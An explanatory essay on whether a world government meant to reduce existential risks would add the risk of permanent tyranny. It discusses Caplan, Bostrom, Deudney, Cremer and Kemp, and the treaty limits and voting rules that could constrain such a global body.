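The American economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could make tyranny permanent. He points out on Econlib (2005) that the worst totalitarian regimes did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war after 12 years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Such a regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it. As long as freer countries exist, it must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their belief, or fall behind. A totalitarian world state would not have this problem, and no foreign army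 could defeat it.

A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's 2002 definition, even if nobody died, because humanity would lose most of its potential. The essay *Singleton* accepts that a single world government would reduce most of the large existential risks, but not the risk of permanent tyranny. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people could not escape a tyrannical world government by moving abroad.

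Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He fears that exaggerated worries about other disasters could become the excuse for creating it, but he writes on Econlib (2008) that he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, guesses that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 percent.

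*Stable totalitarianism* considers the danger less pressing than some others because it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. But creating a world government would make the first step much easier.

These guesses are too rough to settle the matter, but they show that it depends on whether a global body would remove more risk than it adds. Suppose a world government carried a 10 percent chance of permanent tyranny this century. To reduce existential risk overall, it would have to remove more than 10 percentage points of other risk, which is about 60 percent of Ord's one-in-six estimate. If the chance of tyranny were 2 percent, it would have to remove only about an eighth of it. An agency that only inspected laboratories or counted chips would carry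 almost no risk of tyranny, so even a small benefit would justify it.

Bostrom partly answers Caplan by arguing that a surveillance system designed carefully in calm times might keep frightened governments from building a more oppressive one in a crisis. This is plausible, but a future government could still misuse the carefully designed system.

### Restraint without a ruler

The American political scientist Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, looks for a way to avoid both a world state and war between states. He calls it "negarchy", an order in which members restrain one another and nobody rules. His model is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states belonged to a union but the central government had no monopoly on legitimate force.

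For nuclear weapons, this would mean dispersing control rather than giving the weapons to a world army. Several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them, and the procedures would be slow enough to prevent a surprise attack. Deudney also argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it could do without much of the military power that states can turn on their own people.

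Craig replies that such a system would still need intrusive powers to find hidden bombs. He thinks only the United States could lead it, and that Russia and China would therefore refuse to join, as Stalin refused the Baruch Plan. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, objects that Deudney does not explain how the world could reach such a system without too much violence or hierarchy, and that he draws too heavily on Western thought. The American example is also a warning, since it ended in civil war.

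But a world state would need the consent of the same great powers, and would require them to give up much more. Deudney's approach at least lets governments start with small steps. The American and Soviet arms treaties, with their mutual inspections, were such steps, although the last one has expired.

### Who decides which risks count?

A global body also needs a definition of the dangers it may act against. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the most influential definitions come from a small and unrepresentative group. In Bostrom's early work, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches a very advanced level of technology. A billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without much technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.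 Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which this view largely rests.

They also warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against catastrophe will do more harm than good. If a body's founding treaty required it to protect humanity's "potential", one director could use that word to justify banning a technology and another to justify forcing it on unwilling countries. This criticism has less force against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which defines catastrophe by deaths and lost output. Most people would want to prevent those, whatever their hopes for the distant future, but they may still disagree about how much freedom to give up.

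Ordinary people would find it hard to hold such a body to account. Bostrom himself lists this among the dangers, because a world institution would be further from citizens than any national government and might drift from their interests. The Cato Institute adds that voters already know too little about their national governments. Only about half of eligible Europeans voted in the 2024 European Parliament election, even though the parliament has real power over their laws. *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch* (2022) nevertheless proposes an elected World Parliament and a standing UN army. Elections would give people some say, but most voters would probably know very little about the candidates.

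### Limits on the body itself

Ord compares designing a global body to writing a constitution for humanity. National constitutions limit the powers they grant, and a treaty could limit a global body's powers in similar ways.

The simplest limit is a narrow mandate. A treaty that names a few dangers, such as engineered pathogens, makes it easier to see when officials exceed their authority. But the body may be unable to act on a new danger, so members need a way to add it to the treaty by a large majority.

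Dividing powers would make the body harder to capture. One group could inspect, another decide whether a state had broken the rules, and a third choose the penalty. Bostrom suggests a similar design for surveillance, in which the system works only with the permission of several independent parties and each official sees only the information needed for the job. He admits that nobody knows how well this would work in practice.

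Courts could check whether the body had exceeded its mandate. The EU's top court can annul decisions of EU institutions, but the International Court of Justice has no clear power to strike down a decision of the Security Council. Because a court may take years to rule, the body's founding treaty could let it act at once in an emergency but require judges to review the action within weeks.

Expiry dates force members to decide whether to keep a power. The sanctions the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so the United States and Britain could keep them in place for years by refusing to lift them. But if members can veto renewal, one country can end a useful check, as Russia did when it blocked the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Renewal by a large majority, with no veto, would avoid both problems.

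### Equal votes or the consent of the powerful

Small states usually want equal votes, because a catastrophe could destroy them even if they did nothing to cause it. The 129 least populous UN members are enough for a two-thirds majority but have less than a tenth of the world's people. Large countries are unlikely to give such a majority power over their security.

| Voting rule | Example | Main drawback |
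|---|---|---|
| One vote for each state | UN General Assembly | A small share of humanity can outvote the rest |
| Votes according to financial contributions | IMF | Poor countries have little say, and the United States can block the biggest decisions |
| Majorities of both states and people | EU Council | Populous countries can block more easily, whatever their part in the problem |
| Consent of named powers | UN Security Council | Those powers are exempt from enforcement |

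The EU Council usually needs the support of 55 percent of member governments, representing 65 percent of the population, to pass a decision. This protects small states better than votes by population alone. But if a global body used this rule, India and China, with about 35 percent of humanity, could almost block a decision together. The United States, with about 4 percent, could not come close, though it has thousands of nuclear weapons and many of the leading AI companies.

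The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a majority of states can adopt a treaty without binding the states that matter most. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty and one voted against. It took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so it has not required any of them to give up a warhead. Five of them belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty lets them keep their weapons.

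Members could use different voting rules for different decisions. New limits on what states may do could require the consent of the main powers, while a majority could order an inspection or publish a finding. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did something similar when they voted to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A great power might accept such majority decisions because it would already have agreed to the limits.

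A great power could still leave if it disliked a finding, which gives it something close to a veto under any voting rule. Other members can discourage it from leaving, for instance by cutting off trade in the technology concerned. But a body strong enough to stop a great power from leaving would have to be close to a world state and would carry much of the risk that Caplan describes.
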